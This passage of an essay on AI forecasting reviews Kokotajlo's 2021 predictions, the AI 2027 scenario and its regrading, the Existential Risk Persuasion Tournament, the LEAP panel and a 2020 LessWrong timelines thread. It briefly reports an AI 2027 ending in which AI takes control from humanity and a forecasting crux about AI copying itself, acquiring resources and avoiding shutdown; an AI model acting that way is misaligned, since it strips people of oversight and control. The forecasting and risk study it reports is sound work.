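He also expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, but Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* gives the actual date as late 2022. Some of his predictions were too cautious. He imagined hundreds of millions of people talking regularly to chatbots in 2026, and by the time of the interview he put the number in the billions.

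A LessWrong user had already graded the first three years. Spicer (2025), in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*, picked out 35 claims:

| Year | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

The share of claims that were fully right fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024, as one would expect when a story builds on its own earlier guesses. Spicer thought the claims about technology were more accurate than those about society.

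Spicer graded the claims in about an hour, mostly by intuition. Some, such as "the hype is building", were hard to grade. Collier counted the claim that 2024 would bring no substantially bigger models as a miss, while Spicer named it as one of the most impressive. Spicer also changed several scores after hearing from Lifland, who published *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo two months later. *AI 2027* cited the evaluation as evidence that Kokotajlo's predictions had held up. The evaluation is therefore less independent than it looks, although Lifland had not checked every score and did not endorse them all.

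It is also hard to say how surprising the result is. Nobody has graded a batch of rival stories from 2021, and people remember this one partly because it came out well. Kokotajlo thinks he was lucky to get the exact years, but luck is a poor explanation for getting the order of the technical steps right. He says he took the language models of 2021 and kept asking what the obvious next use for them would be. Because the essay was about AI and looked years ahead, it is better evidence for judging *AI 2027* than anyone's place on a leaderboard.

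### Making *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo had meant to continue the story past 2026, and four years later he had a team to help him. In the meantime he had worked at OpenAI and then started a research group, the AI Futures Project. Lifland, who had co-founded Sage, joined him. So did Thomas Larsen, who had done research at Yudkowsky's institute, and Romeo Dean, a computer science student at Harvard. Alexander volunteered to rewrite the text in a livelier style. Because he and Larsen are among the authors, the text has a direct link to the rationalist community, not only shared habits.

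*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander et al., 2025) follows a fictional company called OpenBrain, which automates its own programming, uses AI to speed up its research, and has superintelligent AI by the end of 2027. In one ending, the race continues and AI takes control from humanity. In a more hopeful ending, which the authors wrote afterwards, OpenBrain slows down. The authors worked forward through the story a few months at a time until they reached an end, then discarded the draft and did it again. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out how such events might unfold, and on comments from more than 100 readers.

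Much of this would have been familiar on LessWrong. The scenario attaches dates and numbers to its claims, and the authors published probability distributions alongside it. They invited bets and promised thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios. They also published a disagreement within the project about when AI would outperform the best human programmers. FutureSearch, a company that co-wrote the timelines forecast, reports that its forecasters expected this to take about three times as long as the other authors did (FutureSearch, 2025).

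The narrative form of *AI 2027* was its largest departure from tournament practice. Kokotajlo told Collier that stories complement ordinary forecasts because writing out every step can show that a future is more plausible than it seemed, or that it has plot holes nobody can fix. He added that stories can also stop people from talking past each other about abstractions like "fast takeoff", but conceded that a full story is much less likely to be true than a few specific claims. Collier told him that parts of *AI 2027* had struck her as science fiction. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Filan suggested that the date and general course of events were meant to be reasonable, while many of the concrete details were unlikely.

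The title caused a misunderstanding about the date. In November 2025 the authors added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely single year for AGI, and that their medians were somewhat later. The most likely year and the median can easily differ. If someone gives 10% to 2026, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% to 2029 and spreads the remaining 45% over later years, their most likely year is 2027, but the running total doesn't pass 50% until 2029. A reader who knew only the title would have placed this person's median two years too early.

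### Scoring the scenario as it unfolds

The authors had promised to make it possible to judge who was right, and in February 2026 they started with themselves. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the scenario with events:

| Measure | Scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annual revenue at the end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
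| Leading company reaches a value of $500 billion | June 2025 | By October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

Other forecasters had also overestimated scores on the coding test. Respondents to a survey analysed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* predicted a top score of 88% by the end of the year, but the best score was 81%.

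For each quantity they could measure, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated how fast the world was moving compared with the story. Overall they put the pace at about 65%. The scenario had AI taking over all coding around the start of 2027, 21 months after publication, and reaching superintelligence by the end of that year. At 65% of the pace, the two dates become

21 / 0.65 ≈ 32 months, or late 2027

33 / 0.65 ≈ 51 months, or mid-2029

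They moved both dates back further, to mid-2028 and mid-2030, because they expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow down.

The 65% depends on some debatable choices. Counting every prediction equally would have given an average of 75% and a median of 84%. The group instead averaged by category, a reasonable precaution because seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power. A second choice concerned the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person. Progress was at 66% of the pace shown in a graph published with the scenario, but the graph contained an error. Progress was at 104% of the pace that the authors' model actually implied. The group reported both figures.

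The AI Futures Project's forecasts then moved earlier again. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. By August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) judged that the world was moving at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed. At 75%, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

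The rise from 65% is an imperfect measure of acceleration because the group had meanwhile dropped some older predictions, including one about the coding test on which progress had been slow. The AI Futures Project also recorded some clear misses. In the scenario, China's government consolidated the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which had not happened. The largest numerical error was about how much the public would care about AI, though the authors suspected that they had chosen a poor survey to measure it.

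In November the group changed its mind much more sharply. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration came from AI itself. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from these estimates that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. AI's contribution to research, one of the measures running behind the scenario in February, was now five months ahead of it.

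Everyone who wrote the update now thinks that an AI researcher better than the best human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave this only a 50% chance before 2029. Their estimates of the chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

Even the most aggressive version of the August model gave less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of that size by November. The authors reported this figure themselves and looked for the cause of the mismatch, but reached no firm conclusion. If METR is right, the model predicted progress that was too slow, and its authors have had little time to learn why. The new dates depend mainly on METR's estimate, and METR's own range for the speed-up at Anthropic ran from 1.3 to 3. The authors, who wanted to publish quickly,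 also warned that their modelling might contain errors.

The writer Ramez Naam thinks such forecasts measure the wrong thing. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the scenario with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. The tasks that the original scenario expected AI to complete 80% of the time were 111 times as long as those it managed at OpenAI, and 114 times as long as those at Google. If task length doubles every four months, a factor of 111 is nearly seven doublings, or about 27 months of progress. The scenario had been out for less than 20 months, so slow progress since publication can't explain the whole gap. Most of the gap probably existed from the start, because office work is messier than test problems. But Naam also found that the gap was widening, which a fixed difference would not explain.

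### What a tournament record is worth

*AI 2027* introduces Lifland as the top-ranked forecaster of all time on RAND's platform, and Kokotajlo as someone whose earlier predictions held up. Alexander told his readers that Kokotajlo "got it all right" in 2021, then listed the exceptions. *AI 2027* and Alexander both invite readers to infer from these credentials that people who were right before will be right about superhuman AI.

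Lifland's rank gives this inference only weak support. It shows that he can research an unfamiliar question, put a sensible probability on it and revise it when the news changes. Many commentators on AI have never shown that much, and a terrible record would be a good reason to ignore him. But the questions were mostly short-term and had obvious precedents, which an AI that automates AI research does not have.

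People with equally good records also disagree about AI. The eleven Samotsvety forecasters' estimates of the chance of an AI takeover were almost as far apart as possible. Superforecasters have judged recent AI progress less well than the leaders of AI companies. Todd found that when those leaders promised something in six months, expecting it in six to eighteen months would have worked pretty well. The leaders had not won forecasting tournaments and had an interest in sounding optimistic, but they knew what their companies were building.

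Kokotajlo's record is more relevant. Collier found *AI 2027* implausible in places but was unsettled by how well his 2021 essay had done, and asked him how far it should change her mind. "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either," he answered. The new scenario covers fewer years, which should make it easier to get right. But it predicts more technological changes, including AIs that keep learning on the job, completely new designs and an intelligence explosion, and each adds a chance of error.

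Collier argued to Kokotajlo that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. He replied that people are often wrong about what is extraordinary. He said that economists who rule out growth above 10% a year because it has never happened would have ruled out the Industrial Revolution by the same reasoning, and that growth rates have risen over the long run. Collier agreed that her point was not decisive, but noted that people at almost any moment in history would have been right to predict that they were not about to live through an industrial revolution. They disagreed about which precedents to use, as people often do when they take the outside view of AI.

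The authors also defend themselves by saying they never claimed certainty. *AI 2027* calls its task impossible and compares it to predicting how a third world war would go. They think the attempt is worthwhile because a concrete story can be checked, and because correcting its pace every few months gives them another way to forecast. This fairly answers the complaint that they rely on old credentials, since they are now building a record of AI forecasts. That record is still short and consists largely of intermediate steps such as revenue and coding ability, and the group chose and graded most of the measures itself.

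The group now advocates for policies as well as making forecasts. AI Futures Project posts from 2026 include proposals for regulating American AI companies and Kokotajlo's testimony to a Senate subcommittee, and the November update calls for a pause or a substantial slowdown. People who want a pause have a reason to find early dates convincing, though this doesn't make the forecasts wrong. The forecasters say they might have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views, and that they tried not to look at results while choosing the numbers for their August model.

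In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, a LessWrong post, Nardo (2026) argues that the technical forecasts in both scenarios mostly held up but the political ones mostly did not, just as politics is starting to decide what happens with AI. Since August, the group has forecast only how quickly AI would advance if it went as fast as technically feasible. Some of the authors had been making that assumption all along, although their published notes implied that they had allowed for slowdowns. The new rule makes the forecasts clearer but harder to check, because if governments or companies do slow AI down, as the authors want, nobody will be able to tell whether the dates were right.

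## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In the summer of 2022, while Lifland was collecting Samotsvety's forecasts of an AI takeover, a much larger group was debating the same danger in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The tournament ran from June to October and brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock runs with Josh Rosenberg and the economist Ezra Karger, organised it. Everyone had to state probabilities and explain them, and the institute paid participants for persuading one another. If these practices lead to shared conclusions, the superforecasters and experts should have ended up agreeing about AI.

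### Four months of argument

Karger and Tetlock had applied for a grant in the summer of 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic. Some people said they had seen such a disaster coming, but the two researchers found no systematic survey of what experts expected. Most discussions relied on a table of the philosopher Toby Ord's personal estimates of the risks to humanity, from his book *The Precipice*.

Karger described the tournament's four stages in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. In the third stage the organisers merged these into mixed teams, and in the fourth each team looked at another team's forecasts. Participants could revise their forecasts at every stage, and they wrote more than five million words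 of explanation.

The tournament had 59 questions, according to the economist Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). Every participant had to forecast the main threats, including AI and nuclear war, for 2030, 2050 and 2100. "Extinction" meant fewer than 5,000 people left alive, and "catastrophe" meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Participants also answered a random selection of 45 shorter-range questions, on subjects such as the cost of training the largest AI model.

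The organisers set money aside to reward accurate forecasts for 2024 and 2030, using a proper scoring rule. This can't work for forecasts about 2100, since few people will think harder today for a small payment in 78 years. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), Karger, Tetlock and a colleague had proposed "reciprocal scoring", in which people are paid for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. If those forecasters are good, the best way to predict their answer is to work out the right one. In an experiment with 1,500 members of the public, people paid this way were about as accurate as people paid for being right, and both groups were more accurate than people paid for neither.

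The experiment used questions that would soon resolve, so it can't show that reciprocal scoring works for questions about 2100. Reciprocal scoring could also reward people for knowing what other forecasters think. Superforecasters scored better than experts on it, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small group who often talk to each other. The tournament's headline figures are the participants' own beliefs, for which they received no reward.

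For persuasion, teammates voted on who had given the most useful explanations, and the winners received cash.

### An eightfold gap

These were the median forecasts at the end:

| By 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI causes a catastrophe | 2% | 12% |
| Nuclear weapons cause human extinction | 0.07% | 0.5% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
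| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |

The last two rows use all the experts. Clancy used the tournament's forecasts to ask whether faster science is worth the added danger, and his results changed substantially depending on which group's forecasts he assumed were right.

Debate did little to close the relative gap between the two groups. In their first private forecasts, the AI experts gave extinction from AI a 6% chance and the superforecasters gave it 0.5%. By the end, the difference had fallen by about half, from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, even though the superforecasters had lowered their estimate. The experts' estimate was still eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times at the start. On the decibel scale from Yudkowsky's 2008 essay, the gap shrank only from about 11 decibels to 9.

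Even that change may have had little to do with persuasion. More experts than superforecasters dropped out, and Karger thinks growing public attention to AI safety could have reassured some of those who stayed. He followed the discussions as they happened and found some excellent, while others resembled "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand". One participant forecast that fewer than 100 people would ever live in the future.

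The experts and superforecasters disagreed less about when powerful AI would arrive than about what it would do. The experts' median date for an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of abilities, was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. But the experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%.

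A survey after the tournament asked participants to suppose that AGI arrives by 2070. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. Under this shared assumption, the experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times.

Forecasting habits alone do not explain the superforecasters' low figures. Many of Samotsvety's forecasters were also superforecasters and used the same methods, but their combined estimate of the chance that misaligned AI would take over by 2100 was 25%. A takeover need not kill anyone, so their question was not equivalent to the tournament's. Still, a commenter on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* thought the gap was too large to be explained by wording, and guessed that Samotsvety had spent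 longer on the subject and knew more about the technology. Its members also had closer ties to effective altruism.

### Why they disagreed

The experts also had such ties. According to the tournament's report, 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The organisers had advertised within the movement and through their professional networks, and about 500 people applied. Research assistants then decided who counted as an expert. Karger calls the resulting group a convenience sample, younger and more connected to the movement than most people would expect experts to be.

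This makes the 3% a poor guide to what AI researchers in general believe. It doesn't show that the experts were wrong, because some may have been worried before they started attending meetups. Selection could also have narrowed the gap between experts and superforecasters. Three superforecasters told Karger that they would not take part because they thought the risks were negligible, and the most alarmed experts may have been too busy trying to prevent a disaster. Karger is somewhat reassured that the experts' figures resemble those in earlier surveys, though worried researchers may be more likely to answer those surveys too.

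Another explanation is that the superforecasters started from how often similar things had happened, a method that had worked for them before. The two groups gave almost identical forecasts, about 0.004%, for extinction from natural causes such as an asteroid, where astronomers' data gave both groups a starting point. That agreement counts against the idea that experts exaggerate every small risk. For AI, the sceptics pointed out that people had been predicting human-level machines for decades. They also said it would be very hard to kill everybody, since about two million people live in the Sahara and some isolated tribes need nothing from the rest of the world. The more worried participants replied that past predictions mattered less than how fast AI had recently improved.

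The superforecasters may also not have known enough about AI. One of them, who was more worried than most, recalled that many of his colleagues dismissed the latest progress as more hype, and that he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. He did persuade someone who doubted that a machine could ever understand causes by pointing them to a computer scientist's work on causation. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, similarly found that those who knew least about AI safety worried least. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety, so the survey can't show that reading changes minds.

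The estimates could also depend on how the question is asked. The institute put the same questions to several hundred members of the public. Their median probability of extinction from AI was 2%, between the medians of the two groups in the tournament. The institute then showed them a list of rare events with their true probabilities and asked again. The median fell by a factor of 600,000, to one in 30 million. When the researchers cut the smallest probabilities from the list, several people picked the lowest one left, which suggests that they meant "very unlikely" and had no particular number in mind.

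By 2024, nobody had tried this on the superforecasters or the experts. They may have had their own anchor, because the background material listed seven earlier estimates of the danger from AI, and four of them were 5%. However, both groups saw that list, so it can explain the gap between them only if it influenced the experts more.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, offer a less flattering explanation for the lack of movement. They find it puzzling if participants were carefully weighing evidence, but less so if participants were looking for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, on questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong. In support, they report that the people most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried others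 were. The difference between distant and near forecasts fits this explanation, but it would also appear if those people had correctly understood a danger that lies decades away.

### A second attempt

Critics said that participants had spread their attention across too many topics, so the Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023 with 22 people who discussed only AI. Open Philanthropy paid for this second project. It also recommended a $75,000 prize for the tournament's report, according to Good Ventures, a foundation that follows its advice.

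The eleven sceptics included nine superforecasters. The eleven "concerned" participants were experts recommended by Open Philanthropy's staff and other effective altruists. Over eight weeks, both groups read, wrote and met on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.1% at the start to 0.12% at the end, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed the change to the attention that politicians and the public were paying to AI after the release of GPT-4, rather than to anything the sceptics had told them. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the remaining gap well.

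The institute also asked them to find "cruxes", events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best cruxes was whether the AI evaluator METR or a similar body would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

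One reason this is so small is that consistent forecasters can't expect to change their minds in a particular direction. The institute gives the example of a concerned person who puts the risk at 25% and sees a 20% chance of some reassuring event. If it happens, their estimate will fall to 6.2%. If it doesn't, their estimate will rise to 29.7%:

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% ≈ 25%

The event would matter a lot to this person, but their estimate afterwards, averaged over whether it happens or not, is the same as before. If both sides agree on how likely an event is, neither should expect it to bring them closer on average. A good crux has to be something the two sides disagree about in the short term, and their views of the next few years were too similar. They did disagree about METR's finding, which the sceptics gave a chance of only about 1%. If it came true, the sceptics' estimate of the risk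 would rise tenfold, but only to 1%.

The two groups agreed much more about the distant future. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that within the next thousand years AI would cause at least one of several terrible outcomes, such as extinction or the loss of half the population. The sceptics spread this risk over the centuries, while the concerned group put most of it before 2100. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

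The institute traces this difference partly to assumptions that have little to do with AI. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has, and distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The concerned group started from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. The two groups had again chosen different precedents, and they still disagreed after 80 hours of discussion. Their disagreement may matter less for policy than one would expect from the percentages. One sceptic said that even a 1% risk was high, and when both groups were asked after the original tournament how to spend an extra $10,000 on reducing existential risks, they gave AI the largest share.

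### Scoring the tournament

The participants made their last forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By mid-2025, 38 questions had resolved. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the largest surprises concerned AI. These are the probabilities that each group had given to what happened:

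| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off on every test. On the Olympiad, the experts were about as doubtful as Christiano had been in his bet with Yudkowsky. By the scoring method Christiano and Yudkowsky used, the experts would earn 1.9 bits of credit against the superforecasters. The Olympiad result makes the experts look a little better than it should, because an early result counts only against people who expected it to take longer. People who expect something too soon aren't proved wrong until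 their date has passed.

By contrast, both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Because the superforecasters were more cautious about change, their forecasts were more accurate than the experts' on hydrogen but less accurate on AI.

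*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But the typical participant did no better than a formula that assumed nothing would change, or one that extended the current trend. Many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which suits such formulas. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a great deal, as in the Good Judgment Project, but not enough to beat the formula that extended the trend.

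### LEAP

The institute has since built a panel to collect AI forecasts more often. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduces LEAP, a monthly survey of computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry, superforecasters and the public. It is meant to run for three years to track how the same people's views change.

A forecast of what a panel will judge can be mistaken for a forecast of what will happen. One early question asked panellists what share of the panel would later judge AI progress to have been rapid. *Introducing LEAP* originally described the answers as the probability that progress would be rapid, and the Forecasting Research Institute corrected the report after readers noticed the error.

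Many of LEAP's forecasts were out of date almost at once:

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a coding test, by the end of 2026 | Experts: 14% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | Experts: 3.4 hours; superforecasters: 3.5; public: 3 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
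| Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |

The coding forecast comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, and AI had already reached 33% when the institute published the paper. The second row comes from the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). METR measured the 3.1 hours while the institute was still collecting answers, so the public's forecast for the end of the year was already wrong before the survey closed.

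The outcomes on coding, revenue and work come from Todd, who is on the panel. He had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath's research-level problems by the end of 2026, more than most panellists expected. It reached 40% a year early and 94% by September 2026. LEAP's experts had given a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would help solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-found solution to one of them, on the equations of fluid flow. Todd had given such a solution a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

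Todd attributes his errors partly to how scores on such tests rise. He treated a rise from 2% to 4% as a gain of two points, so he expected a model at 10% to reach 12%. Treating it as a doubling, which would have predicted 20%, would have been a better guide. He was also unsure whether a speed-up that began in 2024 would last, and assumed progress would fall halfway between the old trend and the new one.

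Forecasters did better on the wider economy. Most expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and Todd agrees there hasn't been one. This somewhat supports the superforecasters' view that society absorbs new technology slowly, though they badly misjudged the technology itself.

The superforecasters have also changed their minds more than the experts. LEAP panelists rate how important AI will be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where electricity is an 8 and the rise of humans a 10. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, which more than halved the difference between them. In the same survey, the superforecasters' median date for AGI, if it arrives this century, was 2047, three years before the experts'. They also expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks by 2028, while the experts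 said 2030. The superforecasters on this panel no longer expect slower progress than the experts do, though none of these questions is about extinction.

### Accuracy now and risk in 2100

The organisers had hoped that short-term results would show whose long-term forecasts to trust. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a plan to compare people's accuracy in 2024, 2030 and 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into quarters by their accuracy on the first 38 questions and found no consistent difference in how worried they were about 2100. The correlations between accuracy and forecasts of each long-term risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

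Karger had predicted a year earlier that the result would be muddled. He had compared the third of participants who were most worried about AI with the third who were least worried, and found that they gave similar answers to the short-term questions. If two groups make the same forecasts, no outcome can show which group is better. Only some of the 38 questions concerned AI, and most of those were about how well models would do on tests, while the main disagreement was about whether people would keep control of the models. The experts' better results on the AI questions are a reason to take their AI timelines more seriously, but they are weak evidence for the 3% estimate.

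More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether Bostrom, the author of *Superintelligence*, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. The 22 people in the second project said that no single event by 2030 would change their view of the risk much. Karger isn't sure they are right, because he knows of no good data on whether people can predict how they will respond to new evidence.

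## Which questions AI forecasters chose

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament's questions about AI mostly concerned either scores on tests, which forecasters could soon check, or the state of the world in 2100. Other forecasters made similar choices:

| Case | Date of AGI | Catastrophe | Test scores | Politics and the economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public bets | | The end of the world by 2030 | Olympiad gold, most of the seven milestones | World output by 2044 |
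| Metaculus | Two AGI questions | Extinction within five years of AGI | Conditions inside the AGI questions | World growth five years after AGI |
| Samotsvety | AGI within 20 years and by 2100 | AI takeover by 2100 | | |
| *AI 2027* | Superintelligence by the end of 2027 | Takeover in one ending | A coding test | Company revenue, China's AI policy, public concern |
| Existential risk tournament | Date of an advanced AI system | Extinction and catastrophe by 2100 | Olympiad gold, MATH, MMLU | Growth above 15% in a year |
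| LEAP | Date of AGI | | Coding and mathematics tests | Company revenue, use of AI at work |

The last column is nearly all economics. Politics appears only in *AI 2027*, which is a story rather than a set of tournament questions. It is odd to see so little politics, because superforecasters earned their title in a tournament about politics and economics.

### The 2020 timelines thread

The question of when AGI will arrive appears almost everywhere in AI forecasting, and a LessWrong thread shows how people arrived at their dates. In August 2020, while users were still arguing about what OpenAI's new language model GPT-3 meant, *Forecasting Thread AI Timelines* (2020) invited people to post their "timeline until human-level AGI". It required every answer to be a forecast but did not define AGI.

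Users made their forecasts in Elicit, a tool built by Ought, an organisation that wanted to apply machine learning to complex reasoning. They entered a range of dates and the probability that AGI would arrive within it. For example, to give AGI a 50% chance of arriving before 2050, a user could leave the start date blank, enter 2050 as the end date and type 50%. Elicit turned the entries into a curve from 2021 to 2100, which users could lay over other people's curves. A single figure gave the combined probability that AGI would arrive after 2100 or never.

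A user called datscilly started from the rule that something has a 50% chance of lasting twice as long as it already has. By 2020, AI research had gone 64 years without AGI, counting from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. Under this rule, the chance that AGI arrives within the next *n* years is

*n* / (64 + *n*)

The rule gives a 25% chance of AGI by about 2041, 50% by 2084 and 75% by 2212. datscilly's final forecast combined the rule with an earlier range for the case where current machine learning leads all the way to AGI.

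One reader objected that the rule always makes AGI more likely to arrive in the next few years than in any later period of the same length, even though people had good reasons in 2020 to think that AGI was not months away. Another suggested counting years of researchers' work instead of calendar years. Most AI researchers had entered the field in the previous decade, so that total would double much sooner than the number of calendar years.

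Other people started from the technology. Ethan Perez, a machine-learning researcher, thought existing methods might reach AGI in three stages: human-level language, then vision, then the ability to act. He gave the stages chances of 3/4, 2/3 and 1/2, for a combined chance of 1/4. The remaining 3/4 covered cases where AGI would need new breakthroughs, and he spread most of it evenly up to 2100. His median date for AGI was 2046.

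Kokotajlo gave AGI a 39% chance before 2030, while a user called SDM gave it 5%. Because both had drawn whole curves, a reader could work out a bet from the midpoint, 22%. SDM would pay $78 if AGI came before 2030, and Kokotajlo would pay $22 if it did not. Each would expect to gain the same amount:

Kokotajlo: 0.39 × $78 − 0.61 × $22 = $17

SDM: 0.95 × $22 − 0.05 × $78 = $17

SDM accepted. Kokotajlo pointed out that if he won, he would either be dead or have much less need for money.

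*Reflections on AI Timelines Forecasting Thread*, written by one of the organisers, reports that 14 users posted forecasts, with medians from June 2030 to after 2100. The combined median was June 2047. The organisers gave more weight to forecasts with more votes, so this date partly measures what was popular on LessWrong. It was also earlier than some people close to the community expected. One user noted that Karnofsky gave transformative AI about a 10% chance by 2036, compared with roughly 30% in the thread.

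Part of the spread in forecasts came from leaving "AGI" undefined. In *Forecasting Thread AI Timelines*, Tim Dettmers, who worked on large language models, wrote that AGI was physically impossible with ordinary computers because hardware would soon reach its limits. He saw a chance only with quantum computers, around 2035 to 2037. But he was counting only systems that never make "silly" mistakes. He said his forecast would be pretty much in line with Perez's if an AI could make stupid mistakes and still beat people on average. The gap between their curves therefore came mostly from different definitions of AGI, which the curves alone did not show.

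The organiser thought the vague question had worked surprisingly well, because it brought out differences like this one. A commenter replied that the numbers meant little when AGI could be anything from a set of services that replaces most menial jobs to a system that does everything any human can.

The curves also didn't show people's expectations about politics. Ben Pace, another organiser, first gave a 30% chance to the world reaching a stable state in which nobody could build AGI unilaterally. After a reader called this wildly optimistic, Pace cut the figure to 15% and widened it to include the collapse of civilisation. A successful treaty and a collapse look the same on his graph, because both put AGI after 2100. The graph also doesn't show who would build AGI or whether people would survive it.

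The organiser suggested that later threads cover extinction from biological risks or asteroids, and deaths from nuclear war and climate change. None of the suggestions was about what governments or companies would do with AI.

### Worry, wording and money

Forecasters may have chosen these questions because they already worried about AI, because they needed questions that could be settled, or because funders wanted the answers. Most of the questions fit more than one of these explanations, so the best evidence comes from questions that only one can explain.

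Questions about extinction are evidence that forecasters were worried about it, since someone who only wanted questions that could be settled would not ask about an event that leaves nobody to settle them. Metaculus also specializes in questions about events ten or more years away, although these are poorly suited to scoring forecasters.

Questions about the number of research papers suggest that AI forecasters needed questions that could be settled. In one of the first questions in Metaculus' AI progress tournament, forecasters predicted how many papers on language processing would appear on a preprint site between 2021 and 2030. Papers are easy to count, though few people fear them.

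Metaculus normally rejects a question if settling it would take its staff more than about 15 minutes. It also recommends asking whether someone who could see the future would be able to say definitively whether the event had happened, a test it credits to Tetlock. One of its examples of a question that does poorly on this test is "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" Such a goal is close to what many AI safety researchers fear most, but nobody has a clear way to tell it from a goal that humans supplied.

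*Suggest Questions For Metaculus/ACX Forecasting Contest* gave Astral Codex Ten's readers similar advice. They could ask whether Congress's approval rating would be above 40% on 1 December 2026, but not whether Congress would do a good job that year. An even better question would specify the rating in the first update of a named newspaper's tracker after that date.

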